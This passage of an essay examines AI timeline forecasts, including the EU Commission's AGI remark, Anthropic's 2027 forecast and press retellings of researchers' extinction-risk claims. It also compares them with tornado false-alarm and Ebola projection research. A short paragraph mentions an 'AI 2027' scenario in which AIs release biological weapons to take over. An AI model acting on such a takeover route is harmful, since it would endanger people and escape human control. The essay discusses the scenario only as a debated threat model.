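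It is also unclear whether the forecast changed any policy. Shrishak and Birhane (2025) point out in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that the Commission, in its AI Continent plan, expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They list costs such as the Commission's own text-generating AI project, at about €7 million over three years, and plans to triple Europe's data-centre capacity. But officials might want a writing assistant or more data centres without expecting AI to reason like a person by 2026, though both could still be bad uses of money.

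It is also hard to say whether von der Leyen was wrong, because AI improved a great deal in 2026 and she never explained what "approach" meant.

### Bold at first, cautious when challenged

In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year and meant only that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. "Responsible planning is not guessing the future, it's preparing for different scenarios," the spokesperson added.

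This is a fair summary of von der Leyen's argument about the budget. The spokesperson could also reasonably reject the phrase "human-level AI", which was other people's paraphrase. But von der Leyen had said "we expect", which is a forecast, and the Commission defended it by describing it as preparation.

The sceptics' best complaint about AI timelines is that a speaker can attract attention with a bold claim and then, when challenged, retreat to a cautious one that hardly anybody would dispute. People who heard the bold claim in May might never hear the cautious one in November. This can happen without anyone planning it, because one person writes the speech, another answers the press, and each chooses wording that suits the moment.

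The earlier example shows how large the speaker's unfair advantage can be. A listener who started at even odds should have 89% confidence in the company if Anthropic's 50% forecast comes true, and 35% if it fails. With a 28% chance of success, halfway between Anthropic's 50% and Greenblatt's 6%, these average out at 50%. Now suppose Anthropic takes credit for a 50% forecast if it succeeds, but persuades the listener after a failure that it only meant 25%. Confidence after a failure is then 44%, and the average rises to 57%. The company can expect to gain seven points of trust without knowing anything more about AI.

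Anthropic is not known to have done this, and Clark stood by the forecast six months after the company made it. But the submission contains the cautious sentence, which Anthropic could cite later.

### Who should answer for the companies' dates?

Marcus partly blames campaigners for the companies' power, because their warnings gave the companies free publicity. His main example of the harm is a dispute between Amodei and Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary. In Marcus's account, Amodei resisted letting the government use his AI for mass surveillance and autonomous drones with no human in the loop, and Hegseth turned to Altman, who signed a weaker contract. Marcus fears that governments will now use unreliable AI in war, and that people will ignore the warnings when real AGI arrives.

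The example supports part of Marcus's argument, because officials who believe a technology will soon decide the fate of nations have a reason to want control of it. But he suggests only that hype was "perhaps in part" why Hegseth was so aggressive, and a defence department could want a surveillance tool because it already works well enough.

Even if hype did influence Hegseth, the government had heard it directly from a company. In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic urged the administration to treat powerful AI as "a critical national asset" and to build 50 gigawatts of extra power for the industry by 2027. It also asked the government to find every case in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add AI, which Anthropic sells, to that work. Some of its other requests, such as government testing of AI models for national security risks, would have imposed costs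 on AI companies, so the submission was not simply a sales pitch. But its forecast made all the requests seem more urgent.

Advocates who have nothing to sell can therefore object that critics are blaming them for other people's forecasts. The von der Leyen episode supports them, since the Commission named three chief executives and a professor, but no campaign group. So does Greenblatt's example. He thinks society is "massively underpreparing" for AI this powerful and that such AI is more likely than not to exist within ten years, yet he publicly gave Anthropic's date a 6% chance. If that date passes without such AI, it will be unfair for him to lose credibility along with the company, which is the kind of spillover Toner worries about.

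Company forecasts are sometimes hard to separate from warnings about AI. Ord observes that AI boosters and people worried about extinction both talk a lot about short timelines, because an early arrival would matter so much. Bengio, whom the Commission cited, also led the International AI Safety Report, and Anthropic campaigns about the dangers of its own product. An advocate who has used Amodei's dates to alarm a minister can't disown them in 2028 by saying that Amodei had a product to sell.

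### A test for afterwards

When a date has passed and the speaker claims to have been planning, it helps to ask whether they would have taken credit for foreseeing the event if it had arrived on time. If so, they were predicting, and the miss should count against them. The Cabinet Office, by contrast, would not take credit for foreseeing a pandemic that matched its reasonable worst-case scenario.

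Nobody can observe what a speaker would have done, but there is usually evidence from before the date came into doubt. Speakers who are predicting tend to argue that the date is likely, while someone who is only planning needs to show just that its probability clears the cost-loss threshold. Anthropic argued for likelihood in its announcement, offering its own new products, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code, as further evidence that powerful AI "will arrive soon".

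Another useful test is whether the advice still makes sense without the date. Von der Leyen's does, because a flexible budget is useful whenever AI arrives. The Commission could have withdrawn her prediction about next year and kept her planning advice.

If a speaker has worded a forecast both strongly and weakly, listeners should judge it by the strongest wording that the speaker chose freely and did not correct before the date came into doubt. By this rule, Anthropic predicted a more than 50% chance of powerful AI by early 2027, and it should answer for that forecast in July 2027.

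OpenAI's timeline is harder to classify as a forecast or a goal. In autumn 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced that the company was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He described the company's dates as internal goals that were "how we plan and organize", and said OpenAI might be quite wrong about them. Greenblatt could not tell how much of this was prediction and how much was ambition. A company can miss a goal because it worked too slowly or because it chose an unrealistic date, and only the second is a failure of foresight. OpenAI could settle the question now by publishing the probability it assigns to meeting the goal.

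Someone who only says that an event "could" happen can't be proved wrong, but gets no credit if it happens. Even Greenblatt, whose estimate was 6%, could truthfully have told the White House that powerful AI could emerge as soon as late 2026.

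## How "more than 10% within a decade" became "by 2030"

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a thread on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reprinted the post with replies from two researchers who still worked at the company. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade".

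Coxon was reporting what other people believed, and he gave a date about four years away but no probability. Hubinger gave his own probability, for the ten years ending in September 2036. Neither wrote that there was a 10% chance of extinction by 2030. But it was easy to read them that way, because Hubinger began his reply with "Jacob is correct here", and anyone reading quickly could confuse "the end of the decade" with "within the next decade".

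In a follow-up that NDTV quotes, Hubinger called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which each AI designs a better one.

### Six retellings

Writers changed the two claims in different ways. Coxon's resignation was covered by Harding for the Daily Wire, in *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*, and by TRT Haber in Turkey, in *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı*. Chen (2026) wrote *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* for a small AI news site. The Irish Times ran a column about how ordinary people should respond. Marcus (2026) replied to Coxon's CNN interview in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, and the tech critic Paris Marx wrote a sceptical essay for the news site Zeteo.

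| Original | Retelling | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon: AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" | Harding: Coxon shared that the product "could kill us all" | Other people's belief became his own claim |
| Coxon: "by the end of the decade" | TRT Haber: within 10 years | About four years became ten |
| Hubinger: ">10% within the next decade" | The Irish Times: a "more than 10 per cent chance" by the next World Cup | Ten years became less than four |
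| Hubinger: ">10% within the next decade" | Marx: "we might just have 10 years left" | A probability became a countdown |
| Coxon's date and Hubinger's number | Chen: "10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon" | Two claims became one that neither man had made |
| Coxon: "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | Marcus: "AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030" | A possibility became a prediction to deny |

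In the body of his article, Chen attributed each claim to the right man and gave the right period for it. The merged version appeared in the headline and the search description, which many people see without opening the article.

The Irish Times columnist opened with a joke, asking why anyone should pay into a pension if there is a more than 10% chance that everyone will be dead by the next World Cup, in the summer of 2030. The column attributed "that specific forecast" to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic. The whistleblower was Coxon, but the estimate was Hubinger's, and it covered a decade. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over ten years, only about 4 of those 10 percentage points fall before the World Cup. Hubinger may not spread it evenly, and his post gave no way to tell. The columnist ended by putting the odds of humans still existing in 2030 at "almost 90 per cent", which subtracts the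 full ten-year risk. An even spread would give about 96%.

Marcus's headline is a rebuttal, and it will very likely turn out to be true. But human survival to 2031 wouldn't make Coxon's sentence false. He wrote that AI's builders believed it "could" kill everyone, and they could sincerely believe that even if it never happens. The flat prediction appears only in the headline, and Marcus was more careful in the article. There he described Coxon as telling Cooper that the human species "might not be here in five years", and he reproduced Hubinger's post in full, so readers could compare the wordings. He also defended Coxon against false stories about his career.

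Coxon told Cooper something less dramatic than either version. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he said, "Right now there's no risk of extinction," and explained that current models aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people on that scale.

### Who moved the date?

Some of the earlier dates came from the people giving the warnings. The same article reports that Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", and told WIRED that his colleagues saw the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity". Samuel Marks, the other Anthropic researcher who replied to the thread, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen "in the next few years". A reader of these remarks could reasonably conclude that people at Anthropic feared a catastrophe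 before 2030. But losing control of AI is not the same as extinction, and none of the remarks included a probability.

Coxon eventually gave a number on 11 September, when he put the chance of extinction in the next ten years at 10% if AI companies don't get things in check. After that, it was no longer wrong to credit him with the 10%, but it was still wrong to attach it to 2030. The celebrity news site TMZ interviewed him and kept his condition in *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026), but it advertised the conversation as telling people "just how much time we have left", even though a 10% chance over ten years doesn't give a date.

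Several outlets reported the claims correctly on the same deadlines. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* kept the speakers' claims separate and gave the ten-year period in its first sentence. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* included the period in its headline and added that the odds were slightly below those of the New York Jets reaching the 2026 playoffs. The comparison is flippant, but it conveys the odds in terms familiar to supporters of a weak team. PBS attributed the end-of-decade fear to some of the people who work on AI, making it clear that Coxon was describing other people's beliefs.

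Even the careful headlines blur the difference between a 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone and the more alarming 10% chance that it *will*. Hubinger almost certainly meant the second, but he put "could" in one sentence and the number in the next, without saying what the number referred to.

Other errors changed the strength of the warning more than its date. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reduced "more than 10%" to 10% and added the condition "without proper safeguards", which was not in Hubinger's post. Briefly's *Shut It Down* called Hubinger a former employee, leaving out the most striking part of his reply, that he agreed with Coxon and was staying.

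### What survival would show

Suppose Hubinger meant exactly 10%, leaving a 90% chance that people would still be here in September 2036. Suppose also that a listener starts out thinking that he and a sceptic who sees no danger at all are equally likely to be right. By the method used earlier for a quiet year, and with the risk spread evenly, the listener's confidence in Hubinger should fall from 50% to about 49% by the summer of 2030 and to 47% by 2036. A listener who had heard a flat prediction of extinction by 2030, and took it to mean 95%, would drop to 5%.

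However, Hubinger wrote "more than" 10%, which could also mean 50%. If he meant 50%, survival until 2036 should cut the listener's confidence to 33%. The wording protects him a little, because nobody can calculate how much credibility he should lose.

Survival is a poor test of an extinction forecast because nobody would be left to observe extinction, so the only outcome anyone can observe counts against Hubinger. Checking the steps behind his forecast is a much more informative test. He has not published a breakdown of his 10%, but as an illustration, it might combine a 50% chance that recursive self-improvement produces superintelligence within ten years with a 20% chance that superintelligence then kills everyone. If 2036 arrives without superintelligence, and the sceptic had given it only a 10% chance, the listener's confidence in Hubinger should fall from 50% to about 36%.

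### The complaint that the number has no basis

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book about prediction, would still object if 2030 were corrected to 2036. She told the Irish Times that predictions are guesses, not facts, and that what people want affects what they foresee. The column quotes two sets of estimates from her book. In 2023, nine expert forecasters put a 30.5% chance on an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200. In another study, 89 superforecasters and other experts put the chance of AI causing extinction by the end of this century at 0.38%. Véliz concludes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless".

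Those studies asked about different events and different dates, which explains some of the gap but hardly an eighty-fold difference. Her evidence is good, but it fits badly with her other judgement that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, since someone with no clue couldn't tell which estimate was closer. Todd's comparison is another reason to hesitate over that judgement, because he found that superforecasters were among those who had underestimated AI progress the most.

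Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* makes the same complaint more rudely, comparing the insiders' percentages to a late-night argument in a student dormitory. It argues that nobody has a framework for assigning probabilities to such things. This criticism is largely fair to Hubinger's post, and his 10% is better evidence of how worried he is than of how large the danger is. He had no past extinctions by AI to count, as a volcanologist can count past eruptions. He also did not explain how he got his number or, as GDN Online noted, how AI might wipe people out.

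But rejecting the number doesn't make the danger zero. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Kaplan, an AI expert who teaches at Stanford, called extinction by AI a "made-up risk" and ranked it with aliens landing tomorrow, because the probability "appears to be fairly low". He gave no method for that estimate either. Cheap precautions don't depend on an exact figure, but anyone who wants to stop the industry needs better support than a post on X.

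Amodei objected to the number for a different reason. In International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*, he agrees with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" but complains that a fixed percentage makes the danger sound like "a roll of the dice". He thinks the chance of disaster is very low if the industry and governments take the right paths, but could be higher than Hubinger's figure if they take the wrong one. His view may be compatible with Hubinger's figure. With a 2% risk on a good path, a 20% risk on a bad one and even odds of taking either, the overall risk would be 11%. Amodei's version makes clear that the risk depends on people's choices, which a single number hides, but it is harder to hold him to because he gave no figure for either path.

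Marcus's best argument doesn't depend on the date or the percentage. Even if superintelligent machines wanted to take over, he writes, someone still has to explain how that would lead to "the complete annihilation of the human species", and he has never seen a sophisticated answer. Yudkowsky and Soares tried in their book, and he found that part weak. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs release biological weapons in major cities, so a proposed route exists, though critics can doubt each step. Marcus's argument applies even to Hubinger's original claim, so a reply that only pointed out the word "could" would leave Marcus's main objection unanswered.

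### Were insiders the right people to ask?

Philip Ball argued in Prospect that journalists hardly examined where the claims came from, because they assumed the people making the technology must know best. The linguist Emily Bender complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", with critics ignored or confined to a "sceptics box". Ball notes that when Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only say "Wow. Oh my god."

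Ball and Bender's objection is strong against the retold claim but weaker against Coxon's original sentence. Coxon spent three years inside two AI companies, so he is well placed to say what his colleagues believe. Marcus accepts this, and thinks the thread was valuable because of it. Coxon is much less well placed to say what would kill eight billion people, which depends on biology, war and politics as well as AI. Writers who changed "AI's builders believe" to "Coxon says" therefore replaced a claim about a subject he knew with one on which Ball and Bender had good reason to doubt him.

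### Was the alarm an advertisement?

Marx cautioned against trusting the industry's account of where AI is heading. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, called the warnings "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that makes a product sound powerful. The computer scientist Wendy Hall was shocked by the posts but suggested that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", since Anthropic and OpenAI were approaching stock-market listings (International Business Times, *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*).

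Coxon had anticipated this and wrote in his thread that it was "not a marketing stunt". He told Axios that he had left before any of his Anthropic equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value (*Scoop*, 2026). RadarOnline's *This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined* (2026) mentions that he still owns shares in OpenAI, but he had just accused that company, in a post with more than 100 million views, of behaving irresponsibly. Hubinger is a more plausible target because he still works for Anthropic. Even so, "we do not yet have a plan" would be an odd way to promote a company that is about to sell shares.

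According to the editor's summary, Soares took the other side in Zeteo's debate, arguing that the threat is real and that people must heed the warning signs immediately. This answers Marx only if the signs are convincing regardless of who profits from pointing them out. Sceptics can also accept that the warners are sincere and still object, as Marcus does, that their warnings enrich the companies. Giving up one's shares is a good reply to an accusation of lying, but not to Marcus's objection.

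### Concern and distrust

The warnings attracted attention. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the odds of catastrophe had become "a gut-level question" for lawmakers, investors and millions of other people. Within days, the heads of rival AI companies agreed on the need to slow down, according to Newsit's *Τζέικομπ Κόξον*, while China dismissed the American executives' fears as scaremongering.

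President Trump called the warnings a hoax and compared the people making them to those who had said "We’ll all be dead in 12 years because of Global Warming". His comparison probably rests on an earlier mishearing. In 2018, UN climate scientists said that emissions would have to fall by almost half by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C, not that everyone would be dead by then.

Jones thinks the public no longer knows what to believe, but he offers no measurement of this. The one survey figure he cites, that 89% of people support regulating AI, suggests they still care. The political reactions don't show what effect the retelling had either. Trump's post doesn't mention 2030 or 10%, and he had other reasons to oppose regulation. To separate the retelling's effect from that of the original post, a pollster could show Hubinger's post to some people and a "by 2030" headline to others, then ask both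 groups how worried they were and how much they trusted Hubinger.

Distrust can also begin with people who heard Hubinger correctly. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes Hubinger's actual words and still finds "some serious miscommunication going on". He believes Hubinger is sincere but thinks the post reads like a fun fact about the office. He thinks someone who really expected a 10% chance of extinction would be frantic. He is just as puzzled by Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher. In November, Shlegeris put "maybe 20%" on AI preventing people from living normally within a year, whether by killing them, enslaving them or causing a war, and added several qualifications.

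Coxon says that colleagues who share his fears stay at AI companies because they hope to make the technology safer. That is a respectable reason, but to a stranger, continuing to work there may still seem inconsistent with warning of the danger.

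## What weather-warning research shows about false alarms

Toner and others fear that AI warnings will lose credibility when predicted dates pass without the predicted event. Weather services have had the same fear about false alarms for decades, and they can test it because they issue many warnings and check each one afterwards.

In the United States, the National Weather Service issues a tornado warning when a tornado looks imminent or has already appeared. The warning names an area and a period, and it carries no probability. If no tornado touches down in that area during that time, the service counts a false alarm. If one does, it counts a hit. The false-alarm ratio is

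false alarms ÷ (false alarms + hits).

If an office issues 20 warnings and tornadoes follow 5 of them, its false alarm ratio is 15/20, or 75%. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) puts the national ratio at 74% over five years. As the cost-loss rule showed, a ratio that high doesn't mean the forecasters are bad at their job.

Many weather officials believe that too many false alarms make people complacent. Trainor and colleagues cite the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book *Cry Wolf* for this belief, and later laboratory work on other kinds of alarm mostly supports it. In some of the studies that LeClerc (2014) reviews in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, people reacted more slowly to unreliable alarms. In others, they responded about as often as the alarm was right, so they answered about 30% of the time if it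 was right 30% of the time. Roulston and Smith had assumed that the public responds in a similar way, but the field evidence LeClerc reviews is more mixed, and most people who evacuate for a hurricane that misses them will evacuate again the next time.

### Do people shelter less where warnings often fail?

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado casualties across parts of the United States with widely differing rates of false alarms. They estimated that tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, after accounting for factors such as the tornado's strength and the length of notice.

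Deaths are a better measure than survey answers, because people surveyed can misremember or give the answer that sounds responsible. But death counts don't show who heard a warning and ignored it. Places where tornadoes are hard to predict may also have flimsier houses or more storms at night, and any such difference that the economists didn't control for would look like a cry-wolf effect.

Trainor and colleagues telephoned households within a month of each of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, and 804 people described what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have acted. By the study's estimates, a ratio ten percentage points higher lowers the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, so if half the residents would otherwise have acted, about 45% would. It lowers the odds of sheltering, relative to doing nothing, by about 39%.

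Trainor and colleagues thought this was the first direct quantitative evidence linking the false-alarm ratio to behaviour, but they urged significant caution. Only 11% of the households responded to the survey. The county ratio also took at most 17 values, one for each event, so other differences between the counties could explain the link. In two of the counties, Tulsa and Denver, the event was itself a false alarm. The researchers averaged each county's ratio over three years, including the year of the event, so the false alarm in Tulsa raised the county's ratio and also gave its residents less to shelter from.

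A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found that people in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were no less likely to say they had acted on a tornado warning. The number of warnings a county had received made no difference either. The study analysed four online surveys of about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and matched each person to a county by postcode.

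Imprecision is a poor explanation for the null result. Based on the published p-values, a false-alarm ratio ten points higher could plausibly have lowered the odds of acting by at most about 3% in one pair of surveys and 6% in the other, far less than the 18% that Trainor and colleagues estimated. It could also have raised the odds.

The two studies measured different things. Trainor's respondents described something they had done within the past month, while Lim's could have been recalling a tornado from much longer ago. Lim's counties also had an average false-alarm ratio of about 87%, and around 30% of the participants lived where no warning in five years had been followed by an observed tornado. Perhaps a rise from 50% to 60% changes people's habits more than a rise from 85% to 95%, because by then anyone inclined to stop responding to warnings has already stopped. That would reconcile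 the results, but neither study tested it.

Forecasters have become more sparing with warnings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes "a higher threshold for warning" that has led to more missed tornadoes. Simmons told the paper that reducing false alarms still had merit.

### Almost nobody knows the ratio

Surveys don't support the assumption that people notice false alarms, which is the first step in the argument that false alarms erode trust and so stop people from sheltering. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to rate how frequent false alarms were in their area from 1 to 10, about 65% answered 1 or 2, although the official ratio in most of those areas was above half. Lim and colleagues' participants put their local ratio at 39% on average, less than half the true figure. In the larger study, people's beliefs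 didn't correlate with their county's record.

One reason is that the weather service has no routine way of announcing that a warning was false, so people have to work it out from what they see and hear. Most of Trainor's respondents had also just had a real tornado nearby, which may have made false alarms seem rare.

Oddly, the actual false-alarm ratio in Trainor's study predicted what people did, but the ratio they perceived did not. People might become less likely to act on warnings after repeated false alarms, even if they can't estimate how many there were. Or the actual ratio might be correlated with something else about those counties that affects how people respond. Trainor and colleagues admit that their causal explanation is incomplete.

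*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that people who perceived more false alarms and missed tornadoes trusted the weather service less, and that people who trusted it less had weaker intentions to respond to future warnings. Mistakes may reduce trust, but people who already distrust the service may also remember its mistakes better. Trainor and colleagues, who also found that trusting people reported fewer false alarms, thought the influence probably ran both ways. Ripberger's respondents were also saying what they would do in a hypothetical emergency, which is easier than taking shelter in a real one.

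Lim and colleagues found that people who thought there were more false alarms were more likely to say they had acted on a warning. The odds rose by about 8% for every ten-point increase in their estimate of false alarms. An earlier study by Jauernic and van den Broeke, which Lim and colleagues cite, had found the opposite. Lim's result may reflect who notices false alarms, since people who take shelter at every warning are more likely to remember the times nothing happened than people who sleep through the warnings.

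Their participants also said they would take a false alarm well. About 58% agreed that it would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess the next warning. On a five-point scale, imagined relief was 1.6 points higher after a false alarm than during the warning, and anger did not change. People tend to flatter themselves when reporting intentions and imagined feelings, but these answers show little sign of a public backlash.

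### Mistakes, near misses and lies

The public distinguishes between kinds of false alarm that the official ratio counts alike. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, about 41% described a reasonable warning that turned out wrong, such as one for a funnel cloud that never touched the ground. Another 35% described a warning with no good cause. Some of them blamed an honest mistake by a spotter, but one complained that "they lied to us". About 7% thought the term meant a siren test or a malfunction, and a few people denied that false alarms were possible with tornadoes.

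So two counties with the same false-alarm ratio might have had different experiences. Storms might repeatedly have passed a few miles from one and caused damage nearby, while the other might have had clear skies. A researcher who counts both as 75% could easily find an effect in one place and none in another. This could plausibly explain the conflicting results, though Trainor and colleagues found no clear link between how people defined a false alarm and whether they took shelter.

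In the same study, having a family emergency plan mattered more than any of this. People without one had less than half the odds of acting, about the same difference the estimates would associate with a 38-point rise in the false-alarm ratio. People who make plans are probably more cautious to begin with, so the plan itself may explain only part of the difference.

### The road-salting experiment

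A researcher has to control who receives false alarms to find out whether they cause distrust. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) did this in an experiment published in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, and LeClerc's dissertation describes it in full.

Students at the University of Washington played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Each night they saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and decided whether to spend $1,000 salting the roads. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $5,000 penalty, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. LeClerc analysed the results of 354 students after removing 34 others, including everyone who had salted every night.

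Most participants also got advice from a computer program, which recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing reached a set threshold. LeClerc varied the threshold between groups. A lower threshold produced more false alarms but fewer missed freezing nights. Half of those who got advice also saw the probability of freezing. A control group saw only the temperature forecast.

All groups had the same weather, with 18 freezing nights. The number of missed nights and the cost of always obeying the program are calculated from LeClerc's figures. Trust is rated from 1 to 6.

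| Threshold for advice | Nights it advised salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Cost of always obeying | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

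The best possible advice, at the 20% threshold, was wrong on 64% of the nights it recommended salt.

False alarms reduced trust, a cry-wolf effect. Averaged across people who did and didn't see probabilities, trust was 2.76 where false alarms were rarest and 2.33 where they were most common. The difference is noticeable but moderate, at a bit under half a standard deviation.

Obedience followed a different pattern. LeClerc measured it by how much more often people's choices matched the advice than did the choices of a control group that never saw it. Obedience was highest at the 20% and 30% thresholds. At 40%, people's choices matched the advice no more often than the control group's did. People therefore followed the 40% program least, although they trusted it most. Following it would also have cost them the most.

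LeClerc then compared two remedies. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, as Roulston and Smith's reasoning might suggest, made no significant difference to trust, obedience or the quality of decisions. The test was weak because it involved only 73 people and changed the false-alarm ratio by only four points. Still, the higher threshold tripled the number of missed freezes, so it would need some benefit to be worth using.

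Adding the probability worked better. Among people with the 20% threshold, it raised the obedience score from 1.11 to 1.20, where 1 means the advice had no influence. It also cut the expected cost of their choices from about $1,050 a night to $991. Following the advice every time would have cost $920, so seeing the probability closed a little under half the gap. Without it, the average participant did worse than someone who salted every night for $1,000.

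LeClerc concluded that the benefit of stating a probability was much stronger than the cry-wolf effect. That's right for decisions but more doubtful for trust. Seeing the probability raised trust by 0.25 points on average, while trust differed by 0.43 points between the programs with the most and fewest false alarms.

The table also shows no sign that seeing probabilities made people forgive false alarms. Among people who saw them, trust still rose as false alarms became rarer, and it rose rather more than among people who saw only advice. At the 10% threshold, where the program warned on almost every night, stating the probability raised trust by just 0.09 points. These differences are rough, since each group had only around 40 people, but they give little reason to expect that "I only said 10%" will protect a forecaster's reputation after many false alarms.

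*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, a paper on another game with the same cost-loss structure, also broadly supports combining recommendations with probabilities. It reports that flat recommendations to take precautions were less effective than probabilities because their false certainty exposed them to the cry-wolf effect, though flat recommendations were better at persuading people to do nothing. Giving both a recommendation and a probability captured most of the benefits of each. A follow-up study found little evidence that an explanation of how risk had informed the advice could replace the numbers.

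### How much of this applies to AI

Tornado warnings come from one official service, prove right or wrong the same day, and are frequent in much of the country. People who warn about AI speak for themselves, name a few dates in total, and may wait years to find out whether they were right.

Three warnings are too few to establish a source's false-alarm ratio. If the true ratio is 64%, as it was for the best advice in the salting game, the first three warnings will all be false about 26% of the time. If it is 90%, that chance rises to about 73%. Three false alarms should make a listener more suspicious, but a person who has already given up on AI warnings is probably going by what they thought of the speakers to begin with. AI forecasters could partly make up for the small number of warnings by publishing more short-range forecasts, like those that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded.

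A bigger gap is that these studies can't test the spillover Toner fears, in which one speaker's failed date discredits another speaker, because every tornado warning in them came from the same service. The Trainor interviews offer weak evidence that motive matters, since people who think a warner lied are making a different complaint from people who think the weather changed. AI companies have products to sell, which makes an accusation of lying easier to believe, and a listener may not check whether a particular warner works for one.

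The relief that Lim and colleagues found probably doesn't transfer to AI either. Sheltering takes a family half an hour. An AI company that stopped training for six months because of a danger that never appeared would have lost money and perhaps its lead. Its executives would not feel grateful, because a false alarm that leads to losses this large gives people a real reason for resentment.

Both large tornado surveys found that people's impressions of a warner's record can be badly wrong, and this does seem likely to carry over to AI. People underestimate the weather service's false alarms, which it doesn't publicise, but they may overestimate those of AI warners, because critics publicise apparent failures, including, as Hastings-Woodhouse found, some they can't name. A carefully kept record may therefore help a warner's reputation less than it should.

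Trust and action also didn't consistently change together in either the laboratory or the field, so there's little reason to expect them to do so for AI. An official might think AI forecasters are cranks and still fund an office to test dangerous models, because the office is cheap and officials need to be able to say it exists. A poll showing that trust had fallen therefore wouldn't show that preparation had fallen too, nor is a new safety law evidence that warnings have kept their credibility.

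The case for stating a probability alongside the advice is stronger, since two experiments support it and the reasoning isn't specific to ice. But both experiments used repeated decisions with quick feedback, and LeClerc reports an exception. In earlier versions of the salting game, salting was worthwhile once the chance of freezing reached 17%. When the chance was between about 17% and 23%, people who saw the probability salted *less* often than people who saw only the temperature. They were correctly told that it probably wouldn't freeze, and they acted on that instead of on the size of the penalty.

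That range includes Ord's estimate of about one in five for transformative AI within five years. A government adviser who says "20%" is being honest, but some ministers will take it as a good reason to do nothing. Leaving the number out doesn't guarantee action either. In 2008, people in the path of Hurricane Ike heard that they faced "certain death" if they stayed, and 40% of those under mandatory evacuation orders stayed anyway. The adviser would probably do better to say 20% and explain at the same time how much worse it would be to be caught unprepared.

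## Two conditional projections that missed: Ebola in 2014 and Australian interest rates in 2021

A warning about an epidemic can help to stop it, and the forecaster may then look wrong because people listened. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, defended its September 2014 Ebola projection this way. The Reserve Bank of Australia could not use this defence in 2022, when it raised interest rates long before the date it had led people to expect.

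### What the CDC projected

By the end of August 2014, Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported 2,914 Ebola cases. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues used a spreadsheet model to project how many more might follow. They sorted patients into three groups: those in hospitals or treatment units, those in the community with precautions such as safe burial, and those at home without effective isolation. In their model, a patient without effective isolation infected about 1.8 other people, a patient in the community with precautions about 0.2, and a patient in a treatment unit about 0.1.

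Growth therefore depended mainly on the share of patients in isolation. In Liberia that share was about 18% in late August, so the average patient infected about 1.5 others. At 70%, that number would fall to about 0.65, so each round of infections would be smaller than the last and the epidemic would die out.

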